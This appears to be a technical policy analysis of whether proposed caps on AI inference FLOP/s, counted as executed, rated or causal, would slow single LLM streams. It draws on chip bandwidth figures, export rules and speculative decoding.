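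Operators can also avoid cutting either speed or the number of streams by changing the model, because the cap fixes the total number of tokens only for a given P. Switching from a dense model with 405 billion parameters to one with 37 billion active parameters yields 11 times as many tokens under the same cap. Google already markets Gemini 3.5 Flash as four times as fast as other frontier models at less than half the price. If the lower price reflects less arithmetic per token, a cap would make such models more attractive. Some customers would then get a weaker model instead of a slower one or none at all.

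## Does the cap slow one stream if it counts the chips' rated capacity?

An operator under a cap on executed FLOP/s can add chips freely, because only the arithmetic the chips perform counts. If a regulator instead counts the most FLOP/s the chips could perform, every added chip uses up part of the allowance, even if it is there only to read memory. A fast single stream then uses several hundred times as much of the allowance as it would under a cap on executed FLOP/s, but the limits in the best-known proposal are still too high to slow it.

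### Executed, rated and causal counts

Besides executed and rated FLOP/s, a regulator could use a causal count, which includes only the arithmetic that went into one output, such as the next token of one conversation.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a cap on the "compute rate of AI model outputs". Its appendixes define this rate using a "compute causal graph", which contains every digital computation whose result, if different, could have changed a given output. The graph includes the training of the model and the writing of any input that came from another AI, back to the point where a human made a significant change to the input. The total is the "output compute", and the inference compute rate is how fast this total grows from one output to the next. Training adds the same amount to every output, so it doesn't affect the rate. For a single stream with a short text, the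 rate is 2 × P × v, the earlier formula with a batch size of one.

Under this definition, unrelated copies count separately, but they count together when Aguirre uses the cluster's total speed as an approximation. He wants regulators to be conservative and leave out a computation only if there is a clear reason to believe it is independent. The operator of a public chatbot could probably show that conversations between strangers are independent. A company whose 100 agents read one another's messages could not show this for its agents, and the work of the whole group would count towards each agent's later outputs.

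The table compares the counts for Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights on groups of 26 H100s, where one stream can reach about 236 tokens per second in the simple model described below.

| What is running | Executed FLOP/s | Rated FLOP/s | Causal FLOP/s of one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stream on 26 H100s | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.3 × 10¹³ |
| 100 unrelated streams on the same chips | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.3 × 10¹³ |
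| 100 cooperating agents on the same chips | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | up to 3.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 4,000 such groups with 100 unrelated streams each | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 × 10¹³ |

The operator in the last row has 104,000 H100s and serves 400,000 conversations. Its rated count is just over a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, its executed count is 13% of the cap, and its causal count is less than a millionth of the cap.

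Contrary to the claim under test, a cap on the causal count would limit the speed of each copy, to F / (2 × P) tokens per second, but not the number of unrelated copies an operator could run. However, holding Llama 3 70B to 47 tokens per second would take a causal cap of 6.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about 15 million times lower than Aguirre's.

Aguirre's wording supports all three counts in different places. He wants companies eventually to attach an attested FLOP/s figure to each output, which fits the causal count. Whoever runs the hardware would report the total computation performed on it, which is the executed count. A fast-connected cluster "capable of executing" 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need continuing permission from a remote governor, and that threshold refers to rated capacity. His table of risk levels may imply a fourth count, because it prohibits any *model* that exceeds 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Read literally,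 that limit could apply to the combined FLOP/s of every copy of a model at every company that runs it.

Rated capacity is the easiest of the three to check, since an inspector can count chips and look up their data sheets, and it has a legal precedent. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2023) made companies report large computing clusters, defined as machines in one data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. This threshold is the same as Aguirre's, but it triggered a reporting requirement, not a ban, and the order is no longer in force. Data Center Dynamics noted that the order didn't make clear which number format companies should use. For H100s, the threshold would be about 101,000 chips in 16-bit arithmetic and half that in 8-bit.

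The order also shows that a cap's effect depends on how it defines a cluster. If a cap applied to each linked group of machines separately, an operator with a million H100s could divide them into ten groups of 100,000 and keep every group below 10²⁰ FLOP per second. One stream needs at most a few hundred chips, so dividing the fleet would not slow it. Agents in different groups could still send each other text, because text takes very little bandwidth. A cap on rated capacity therefore limits the number of copies only if it covers an operator's whole fleet.

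### Splitting one stream over many chips

When an operator splits a model's weights over several chips to pool their bandwidth, rated FLOP/s grows in proportion to the number of chips, but executed FLOP/s grows only as much as the stream speeds up.

Splitting the work across chips adds communication time, because each chip computes only part of a result and the chips have to add the parts together and share the sum before any of them can go on. Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce. Erdil counts four in each layer of an ordinary model, two in the attention step and two in the block after it. He slices the tables along both dimensions, so only about √N of the N chips take part in each exchange. If those chips pass their results around a ring, adding the parts takes √N − 1 hops and sharing the sum takes another √N − 1. He puts one hop at about a microsecond, based on the lowest-latency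 setting of Nvidia's communication software.

For one stream the arithmetic takes almost no time, so it can be left out. With L layers, h seconds per hop, W bytes of weights and M bytes per second of bandwidth for each chip,

time per token = 8 × L × h × (√N − 1) + W / (N × M)

As N grows, the reading time on the right falls in proportion, while the exchange time on the left rises with the square root of N. At some point the extra hops cost more than the faster reading saves. Setting the derivative to zero gives the number of chips at which the stream is fastest:

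N* = (W / (4 × L × h × M))^(2/3)

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 140 GB of 16-bit weights. Reading them at one H100's bandwidth would take 41.8 milliseconds, and 4 × L × h is 0.32 milliseconds. The ratio is 131, and 131^(2/3) is about 26. Different numbers of H100s give the following speeds (a single one can't hold the weights):

| H100s | Exchanging results | Reading weights | Tokens per second | Rated FLOP/s | Executed FLOP/s | Share of rated |
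|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 ms | 20.9 ms | 47 | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 6.6 × 10¹² | 0.33% |
| 4 | 0.6 ms | 10.4 ms | 90 | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 0.32% |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.2 ms | 156 | 7.9 × 10¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 0.28% |
| 16 | 1.9 ms | 2.6 ms | 221 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.1 × 10¹³ | 0.20% |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 236 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 0.13% |
| 64 | 4.5 ms | 0.7 ms | 195 | 6.3 × 10¹⁶ | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 0.04% |

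Erdil's own figure for the fastest setting is 234 tokens per second on 26 H100s. The small difference arises mainly because he rounds the bandwidth down to 3.3 TB per second.

Going from 2 chips to 26 raises rated capacity thirteenfold but the stream's speed only fivefold. In this model, adding chips beyond 26 can't make the stream any faster, and with 64 chips it is slower than with 16.

The fastest stream therefore needs a cap of at least 3.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s if the cap counts executed operations, but 2.6 × 10¹⁶, nearly 800 times as much, if it counts rated capacity. A rated cap below that level slows a lone stream, though only slightly at first, and going from 26 H100s to 16 lowers its speed by about 7%. Its speed falls to half the maximum at five or six H100s, or roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Below that, speed falls almost in proportion to the cap, because nearly all the time goes to reading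 weights.

### Bigger models and faster links

Erdil applies the same formula to larger models. For GPT-4, using the architecture reported in a 2023 leak, the maximum is 56 tokens per second on 173 H100s. Those two figures imply about 3.6 TB of weights read per pass, or 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters. GPT-4 was reportedly a mixture-of-experts model, so this maximum applies to a batch large enough to use every expert. A single stream would run faster because it reads only the experts its own tokens need.

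The formula leaves out several delays that Erdil includes in his fuller model. Starting an exchange takes 6.8 microseconds before any data moves, launching a computation takes about 4 microseconds, and links between servers are slower than links within one. He also assumes that memory delivers 75% of its rated speed. For Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights, the simple formula gives about 310 tokens per second, while the fuller model gives 152 on 24 H100s. Speculative decoding raises the latter to 189.

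Other parts of the estimate are too pessimistic. Erdil assumes that chips wait for an exchange to finish before reading the next weights, but they could load some of those weights in advance. He notes that one layer of Llama 2 70B takes 1.75 GB, which would fit into the fast on-chip memory of 35 H100s, at 50 MB each. Model designers can also shorten the wait by running the attention step and the block after it in parallel, as some of Google's PaLM models did. This can cut the exchanges per layer from four to two. By the simple formula, a model of Llama 3 70B's size could then reach about 360 tokens per second on 41 H100s.

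A different assumption about exchange delays changes the answer several times over. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research group, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) model a chip with about half the arithmetic and memory bandwidth of a B200. They assume three exchanges per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds among a few chips and 1.5 microseconds among any number above 16. Erdil's simple formula gives about 20 microseconds for one exchange among 128 chips. The table gives their calculated speeds for one stream with a text of 4,096 tokens.

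| Chips | Rated FLOP/s, 8-bit | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 486 | 86 | 52 |
| 32 | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1,200 | 290 | 196 |
| 128 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2,100 | 776 | 661 |

These figures are theoretical limits. The short delays come from specialised links rather than the software most operators use. In a summary of his paper, Erdil says that one of Nvidia's standard protocols takes 30 microseconds to combine even a single byte on a server with eight H100s. The DeepSeek-V3 speeds look too low for a lone stream, because they match a machine that reads all 671 billion weights for every token, while one stream uses only 37 billion per token.

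Davies and colleagues also tested delays from 0.2 to 10 microseconds for Llama 3 405B with a text of 128,000 tokens. Even with slow exchanges, 128 chips ran the stream faster than 8 chips did with very fast exchanges. The largest gains came from cutting the delay below 2.5 microseconds. Links with shorter delays therefore let one stream use more chips, which raises the level at which a cap on rated capacity begins to slow it.

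A single stream still does little arithmetic. At 776 tokens per second, Llama 3 405B executes about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 0.2% of what its 128 chips could do. Davies and colleagues put the share at 1% or less for small batches generally, both on chips with ordinary memory and on chips that store the model on the processor.

A measured result falls in the same range. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta's Llama 4 Maverick* reports that one server with eight Blackwell chips ran that 400-billion-parameter model at over 1,000 tokens per second for a single user. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 1,038, according to Tom's Hardware's *DGX B200 Blackwell node sets world record, breaking over 1,000 TPS/user*. The server's rated capacity is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA says that software changes, including speculative decoding, made the model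 four times as fast as its earlier Blackwell baseline. That speedup would not have counted against a cap on rated capacity, because software changes don't raise a chip's rating.

### How low a rated cap would have to be

One stream starts to slow when the rated cap falls below the number of chips used at the fastest setting multiplied by each chip's peak FLOP per second. The H100 rows use the peak for 16-bit arithmetic, and the last row uses the peak for 8-bit.

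| Model | Estimate | Chips | Tokens per second | Rated FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Erdil, simple formula | 11 H100s | 966 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Erdil, fuller model | 14 H100s | 215 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Llama 3 70B | Erdil, simple formula | 26 H100s | 234 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| GPT-4, as reported | Erdil, simple formula | 173 H100s | 56 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4, as reported | Erdil, fuller model | 460 H100s | 106 | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ |
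| Llama 3 405B | Davies and colleagues | 128 half-B200s | 776 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ |

Most of the thresholds lie between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or not far above. The highest, for GPT-4 in the fuller model, assumes 460 H100s serving a single stream, which no operator would pay for in ordinary service. Davies and colleagues stop at 128 chips because combining results across more would add too much delay, so the true threshold in their model could be somewhat higher.

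Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is about 220 times the highest of these figures and 9,000 times the lowest, so it would not slow any of these streams even if a regulator counted rated capacity and the operator ran one stream at a time. His threshold for remote permission, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, is also above all of them, though only by a factor of two for GPT-4 in the fuller model. He would exempt models from strict liability if they stay at least ten times below the caps, which a single stream at full speed would do. But a much larger model could be limited. The 16-bit weights of a model with 40 trillion parameters, all of them in use, would fill about 1,000 H100s, so a cap of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on rated capacity would barely let one copy run.

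One proposal, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets a rated limit low enough to slow a single stream. It would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. That is about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, in hardware that cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is meant to bring larger groups of chips under inspection, and slower streams would be a side effect. By Erdil's formula, Llama 3 70B would run at 221 tokens per second on 16 H100s, about 93% of its maximum. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would reach about three-quarters of its maximum. GPT-4 at its reported size would not fit, since 16 H100s hold 1.28 TB and its weights take 3.6 TB.

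Above these thresholds, a rated cap reduces the number of streams, as an executed cap does, but it gives the operator no reason to speed up the remaining ones. Each chip counts against the cap whether it is busy or idle, so the operator wants the most value from each chip (v^α × T in the earlier notation), as it would without a cap. It would therefore run fewer streams at the same speed.

In Erdil's results for Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights and speculative decoding, an efficient setup uses 7 H100s to serve 136 streams at 107 tokens per second each, while the fastest setup uses 24 H100s to serve one stream at 189. A rated cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s allows about 101,000 H100s, enough for nearly two million streams in the efficient setup or about 4,200 in the fastest. An operator at the cap would therefore have to give up more than 99% of its copies to make the rest 77% faster. An operator that needs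 only one very fast agent could still run it, since it would use just 24 of the H100s the cap allows.

Aguirre's suggested limit on chip connections would restrict speed more directly. If only eight H100s could connect, Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights could not exceed 156 tokens per second by the simple formula. The rule would need updating with each chip generation because newer chips provide more bandwidth with the same number of links.

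The link between rated capacity and speed also depends on the type of chip. While reading takes most of the time,

tokens per second ≈ rated FLOP/s / (ridge point × bytes read per token)

An operator can therefore get more speed from the same rated allowance by choosing chips with a lower ridge point. In Erdil's fuller model, 24 H100s, together rated at 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, run Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights at 152 tokens per second. The older A100 has about half the H100's ridge point, and 32 of them, together rated at 1.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, reach 132 tokens per second, which is 87% of the speed with 42% of the rated capacity.

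## Could chips built for memory bandwidth keep streams fast under a low cap?

Under a cap on rated capacity, an operator wants as much memory bandwidth as possible for each rated FLOP/s. The H100 is a poor choice because in 8-bit arithmetic it is rated at 591 FLOP/s for every byte per second it can read. Nvidia's H20 is rated at 74, so a stream on H20s would keep its speed under a rated cap roughly eight times lower than on H100s. Chips that keep the whole model in memory on the processor itself are rated at 6 to 9. Large models can't get the full reduction of about 70 times that this ratio implies, because an operator needs hundreds or thousands of those chips just to store one copy.

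### Nvidia's H20

Nvidia made the H20 because the US restricts exports of AI chips to China based on their rated arithmetic. From late 2023, the US measured this mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia adjusted the L20, another chip for the Chinese market, to fit a threshold of 4,800 TPP, according to the hardware site Guru3D. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* describes the whole Chinese line as right at the limits on peak performance and on performance density, or arithmetic per unit of chip area. Because these limits applied to arithmetic, Nvidia could cut the H20's arithmetic and keep its memory fast.

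LMSYS lists the H20's specifications in its account of running DeepSeek-R1 on the chip. The last two rows of the table use the roofline formulas for a model with 70 billion parameters and 8-bit weights.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic, trillion FLOP/s | 1,979 | 296 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Memory, GB | 80 | 96 |
| Ridge point, FLOP per byte | 591 | 74 |
| Crossover batch size, 8-bit weights | 295 | 37 |
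| Fastest speed for one stream, tokens per second | 48 | 57 |
| Share of peak arithmetic that stream uses | 0.34% | 2.7% |

The H20 can do 15% as many FLOP per second as the H100 but should run a single stream 19% faster. Before mass production of the H20 began, SemiAnalysis predicted that it would run language models over 20% faster than the H100, which is close to the H20's advantage in memory bandwidth.

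The difference matters most for the draft treaty that would ban more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, the only proposal whose rated limit was low enough to slow a stream. If inspectors counted equivalents by 16-bit arithmetic alone, an operator could replace the 16 H100s with 106 H20s. By Erdil's simple formula, Llama 3 70B would run at 221 tokens per second on 16 H100s and at 253 on 23 H20s, which together are rated at only 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. GPT-4 at its reported size would not fit in the memory of 16 H100s, but it would fit on 38 H20s. On all 106, with the 120 or so layers that Erdil's figures imply, it would run at about 57 tokens per second, which matches the highest speed he calculates for any number of H100s.

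### How fast H20s run in practice

LMSYS's tests on DeepSeek-R1 show that the H20's bandwidth helps but its slow arithmetic limits output. Each server of eight H20s generated 5,700 tokens per second on inputs of 4,096 tokens. In LMSYS's earlier test, a server of eight H100s generated 22,300 tokens per second on inputs of 2,000 tokens. The H20s thus delivered 26% of the H100s' output with 15% of their arithmetic speed, though the inputs differed in length.

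The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at an ordinary batch size. These are LMSYS's results for 16 chips running one copy of R1:

| Streams per chip | Tokens per second, per chip | Tokens per second, one stream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 52 |
| 12 | 423 | 35 |
| 32 | 675 | 21 |
| 48 | 714 | 15 |

Going from 32 streams per chip to 48 raised output by only 6%. A change in speculative decoding gives a clearer sign of the limit. With one stream per chip, processing four tokens per pass instead of two raised output from 43 tokens per second to 52. With 32 streams per chip, longer guesses lowered it from 675 to 554. (LMSYS prints the same setting beside both of the last two figures, apparently by mistake.)

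The crossover formula explains the reversal. At 32 streams on each of 16 chips, a pass with two tokens per stream handles 1,024 tokens. Each token goes to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so an expert receives 32 tokens on average, just below the H20's crossover of 37. With four tokens per stream, it would receive 64. Arithmetic would then limit speed, and work on wrong guesses would slow output. LMSYS found that the model kept about 1.85 tokens out of two but only about 3.1 out of four, so the useful share fell from 93% to 78%. That predicts a loss of about 16%, and the measured loss was 18%.

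For a single fast stream, the H20 comes much closer to newer chips than its peak arithmetic suggests. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) tested a 1.6-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on eight H20s with 141 GB of memory each. One stream reached 271 tokens per second with an input of about 262,000 tokens. The best reported figure for Nvidia's B300 was 383.7, or 1.42 times as fast. By LMSYS's figures, the B300 has 1.67 times the H20's memory bandwidth and about 45.6 times its peak arithmetic, counting the B300 in 4-bit and the H20 in 8-bit. Someone else measured the B300, so software and settings probably differ. The H20's 271 was also its best result across nine input lengths, and its slowest was 183.

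Both results depended on software as well as bandwidth. On a two-server version of the H20 system, LMSYS got 38 or 39 tokens per second for a single stream without speculative decoding and 148 to 174 with it. Without speculative decoding, the system also had room for more streams, since with inputs of about 8,000 tokens, the longest time per token rose only from 26.4 milliseconds for one stream to 31.7 for sixteen.

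The H20 is much worse at reading input, where arithmetic is the limit. An eight-chip H20 server processed 16,500 input tokens per second in the R1 tests, compared with 52,300 for the H100 server. For V4-Pro, four servers with a total of 32 H20s took 43.7 seconds to read a million-token input.

### How the export rules came to count bandwidth

The US government began to use memory bandwidth as a criterion for chip export controls in April 2025. NVIDIA told investors that on 9 April the government had required a licence to export to China the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of them. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer, not how fast they could run a finished model. NVIDIA (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it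 could no longer use, in a quarter when it sold $4.6 billion of H20s. Fortune (2025) reported that in late July the administration signalled it might allow H20 sales after all.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then set a formal bandwidth ceiling in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), licence officers consider exports of a chip to China or Macau case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if its TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 GB per second. DRAM is the usual kind of computer memory, and the fast memory on an H100 is a stacked form of it. The bureau names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips. The H200 reads 4.8 TB per second according to Nvidia, and President Trump had announced in December that he would allow its export. Nvidia's B200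 fails both tests, with a bandwidth of 7.7 TB per second and a TPP of about 36,000.

The rule shows that a government can write a limit on memory bandwidth and have it checked. An independent American laboratory must test every shipment and confirm the chips' arithmetic performance, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. But the limit applies to each chip, and exporters must report interconnect bandwidth without any limit on it. With 6,500 GB per second of memory bandwidth, one chip could run a model with 70 GB of weights at up to 93 tokens per second. A buyer could run the model faster by connecting several chips, as Erdil's calculations for the H100 show.

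The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition counts only the bandwidth between a processor and its DRAM, so it excludes memory on the processor itself, however fast that memory is.

### Chips that keep the model on the processor

On-processor memory is usually SRAM, which a processor can read much faster than DRAM but which takes up far more silicon per byte. Groq, a chip start-up, and Cerebras, which makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, both designed chips that run models entirely from SRAM. Yuan and Long give Groq's chip a ridge point of 9 FLOP per byte and Cerebras's WSE-3 one of 6. They calculate that with 4-bit weights, two users are enough to keep the arithmetic units on Groq's chip busy and one is enough for the WSE-3. With 8-bit weights, the crossovers are 4.5 and 3 users.

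Nvidia now sells a product of this type, the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips. According to Nvidia, each chip has 500 MB of SRAM and reads it at 150 TB per second, which is about 45 times as fast as an H100 reads its memory. The trade site StorageReview gives each chip's 8-bit arithmetic speed as 1.2 quadrillion FLOP/s, less than the H100's. The ridge point is therefore 8 FLOP per byte, and the crossover is four streams.

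Artificial Analysis measured the LPX at 3,401 output tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, with a context of 100,000 tokens. StorageReview, which published a chart of the results, says this was about four times as fast as the nearest rival. By the two-FLOP rule, a stream at that speed does about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of arithmetic on the weights. Under Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a regulator who counted only executed arithmetic would allow about 470,000 such streams.

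The speed is less than the rack's total bandwidth would suggest. ServeTheHome, a site about server hardware, gives the rack a combined 40,000 TB per second, enough to read 31 GB of weights over a million times a second. But one token can't use all the chips at once. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (Tschand, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) describes Groq's design, in which different chips hold different parts of the model and the token passes from one to the next. If only one chip worked at a time, the stream would read the weights at 150 TB per second. Each full read would take 0.21 milliseconds, allowing about 4,800 tokens per second. The measured speed is about 70% of that, though Nvidia may have split layers between chips or used speculative decoding. Because the token passes from chip to chip, each chip also needs its own few streams to stay busy,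 so a full rack needs many more than four.

The rack can hold a context of 100,000 tokens partly because 50 of Gemma 4's 60 layers attend only to the last 1,024 tokens and so need very little cache. A model without such layers could soon fill the rack's 128 GB.

### Paying for memory in FLOP/s

Small memory is what makes SRAM chips a bad choice under a rated cap. A machine has to store the whole model before it can run one stream, even if each token uses only a few of the weights. If C is one chip's peak FLOP/s, G its memory capacity and M its memory bandwidth, the machine's rated capacity has to be at least the larger of

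(C / G) × size of the model

and

(C / M) × bytes read per token × tokens per second

The first expression is the combined FLOP/s rating of enough chips to hold the weights, and the second is the combined rating of enough chips to read them at the chosen speed. C / M is the ridge point. Yuan and Long calculate C / G in 16-bit arithmetic and get 12.4 trillion FLOP/s per gigabyte for the H100, 817 trillion for Groq's earlier chip and 2,841 trillion for Cerebras.

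By one estimate, DeepSeek-R1 with 4-bit weights takes up roughly 400 GB. Groq's earlier chip holds 0.23 GB, so storing R1 takes about 1,700 chips, with a combined rating of about 3.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Cerebras's wafer holds 44 GB, so storing R1 takes about nine wafers, with a combined rating of about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. An operator running a single copy of this early-2025 model on those wafers would exceed Aguirre's threshold for remote permission, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. An eight-chip H100 server can store the same model and is rated at 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

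An R1 stream running at 1,000 tokens per second would execute about 7.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, only 0.02% of the Groq machine's rating. A cap on executed FLOP/s therefore favours SRAM chips for anyone who wants very fast streams, but a low cap on rated FLOP/s nearly rules them out for large models. Under the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, counted in 8-bit arithmetic, an operator could have 26 Groq 3 chips with 13 GB of memory in total. That would hold 13 billion 8-bit weights, with no room for a cache.

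The export rules are more lenient on the same chips. A Groq 3 chip has a TPP of about 9,600, less than half the January 2026 ceiling, and the bandwidth ceiling applies to DRAM, not to the chip's SRAM. On those two measures it would qualify for case-by-case review, although it reads memory 23 times as fast as the DRAM ceiling allows. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Nvidia was preparing Groq chips for China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the report "totally false", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026).

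Operators can ease the SRAM chips' shortage of memory by pairing them with GPUs such as the H100, which hold the large caches. Tschand and colleagues estimate that the caches of GLM-5.2, a recent open model, could need over 3 TB per chip at the largest batch and context they modelled, far too much for SRAM. Their design keeps the parts of attention that scan the whole text on the GPUs and moves the rest of the decode work to SRAM chips. They calculate that combining Nvidia's Rubin GPUs with LPX racks makes the fastest stream 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as in the best alternative using the same power. Seven of the nine researchers work at Nvidia, which sells both chips. The comparison also holds power constant instead of rated FLOP/s. Each LPX rack has the 8-bit rating of about 159 H100s, so a cap on rated FLOP/s would make the combination much less attractive.

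Tschand and colleagues also ran real models on a server of eight B200s, after altering the decode chips to have more bandwidth relative to arithmetic. The whole system drew 57% of its normal power and kept 63 to 97% of its normal decode throughput. The test also changed the chips' memory capacity and the division of work, so it doesn't isolate the effect of less arithmetic.

### Slow chips with a lot of memory

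An operator can also get a low FLOP/s rating by buying chips with very little arithmetic capacity and plenty of ordinary memory. Skymizer's HTX-301, the chip that Yuan and Long recommend, uses DDR5, the DRAM found in most new computers. A card with eight of these chips holds 512 GB, reads 819 GB per second and is rated at about 29 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, roughly 3% of an H100's rating. The card can store all of R1 at 4-bit precision.

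The card's drawback is speed, which Yuan and Long estimate at about 16 tokens per second for one R1 stream. A server with four smaller cards has twice the bandwidth and is rated at 20.3 tokens per second for each of two users. Neither number comes from a published measurement, but both are well within the memory bandwidth limit. One stream reads 18.5 GB per token, so the card's bandwidth would allow up to 44 tokens per second.

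Even so, 16 tokens per second is more than twice the human pace of about seven that Aguirre assumes. To keep R1 below that pace on this hardware, a regulator would need a rated cap under 2.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, over three million times lower than Aguirre's. Such a cap would ban every H100 and H20, since even a single H20 is rated at 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

Ordinary computers vary widely in the same two ratios. Yuan and Long put Apple's Mac Studio at about 65 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, with 819 GB per second of bandwidth and a ridge point near 80. At that bandwidth, a model with 70 GB of weights could generate up to about 12 tokens per second. Nvidia's RTX Spark, a platform for laptops and small desktops, has 128 GB of memory but only about 300 GB per second of bandwidth, and a ridge point of 833. It has a lot of memory for its FLOP/s rating, but less bandwidth per FLOP/s than any other machine in their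 comparison except the closely related DGX Spark, whose ridge point is 916.

The table applies the two expressions for minimum rating to one stream of R1 with 4-bit weights, at a target of 500 tokens per second, to show what each design gives up. It uses 8-bit ratings, except for the HTX-301, whose published rating is 16-bit, and Cerebras, whose figures imply the same rate in both formats.

| Chip | Rating needed to store R1, FLOP/s | Rating needed to read at 500 tokens per second, FLOP/s |
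|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 9.9 × 10¹⁵ | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Nvidia Groq 3 | 9.6 × 10¹⁷ | 7.4 × 10¹³ |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 5.6 × 10¹³ |
| Skymizer HTX-301 | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ |

A machine has to both store the model and read it fast enough, so the FLOP rating it needs is the larger of the two figures. For the SRAM chips, the larger figure is the rating needed for storage, which is more than 10,000 times the rating needed for speed. For the HTX-301, the larger figure is the rating needed for speed, and an operator would have to split one stream over about twelve cards. Yuan and Long give no evidence that the cards can do this, and the time spent exchanging results between cards could easily use up the gain. The H20 needs about an eighth of the H100's rating for both storage and speed, and LMSYS has shown that eight H20s can run one stream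 of a larger model at more than half the target speed.

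## Which ways of speeding up one agent do use arithmetic?

Operators can speed up an agent by using some of the arithmetic capacity that ordinary decode leaves idle. The large model can check several guessed tokens in one pass, or write several at once. Reading a long file and trying many solutions in parallel also take a lot of arithmetic. A cap on executed FLOP/s affects these methods sooner than it affects extra memory bandwidth, which makes a stream faster without adding any arithmetic per token.

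### Guessing ahead with a smaller model

With speculative decoding, a pass of the large model that yields four tokens saves three readings of its weights. Erdil sets out the procedure:

1. The small model drafts d tokens, one after another, and the server records the probability q that the small model gave each one.
2. The large model processes all the drafted tokens in a single pass, which gives its own probability p for each.
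3. Going from the first token to the last, the server keeps each one with probability p / q, or always if p is larger than q.
4. At the first token it rejects, the server throws away that token and everything after it. It then draws a replacement from what remains of the large model's probabilities after subtracting the small model's, counting negative results as zero.

This produces text with exactly the same probabilities as the large model working alone, so the operator gives up no quality.

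Suppose the server keeps each drafted token with the same probability, a. Erdil puts the average number of tokens per pass at

(1 − a^d) / (1 − a)

whereas Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, use

(1 − a^(d+1)) / (1 − a)

The formulas differ because Erdil's leaves out one token. If the server keeps every drafted token, it can also draw the next one, because the large model's pass has already produced probabilities for it. With eight drafted tokens and an 80% chance of keeping each, Erdil's formula gives 4.2 tokens per pass and the other gives 4.3.

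The large model processes nine tokens, the eight drafts and the one before them, to produce those 4.3. That takes 2.1 times as much arithmetic per output token as ordinary decoding. The small model's work raises the figure to 2.3 if Llama 3 8B drafts for Llama 3 70B. Erdil estimated acceptance rates of 70 to 90% for pairs of Llama models.

Drafting also takes time, so Liu and colleagues divide the tokens per large-model pass by (d × r + 1) to get the speed-up. Here d is the number of small-model passes per large-model pass, and r is the time of one small-model pass as a share of one large-model pass, about 8/70. The table applies this formula to both models in 8-bit on one H100, with short texts and the extra token included.

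| Tokens drafted | Tokens per pass | Tokens per second | Arithmetic per token, against ordinary decode | Arithmetic done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 48 | 1 | 6.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s |
| 2 | 2.4 | 95 | 1.3 times | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| 5 | 3.7 | 112 | 1.8 times | 2.8 × 10¹³ |
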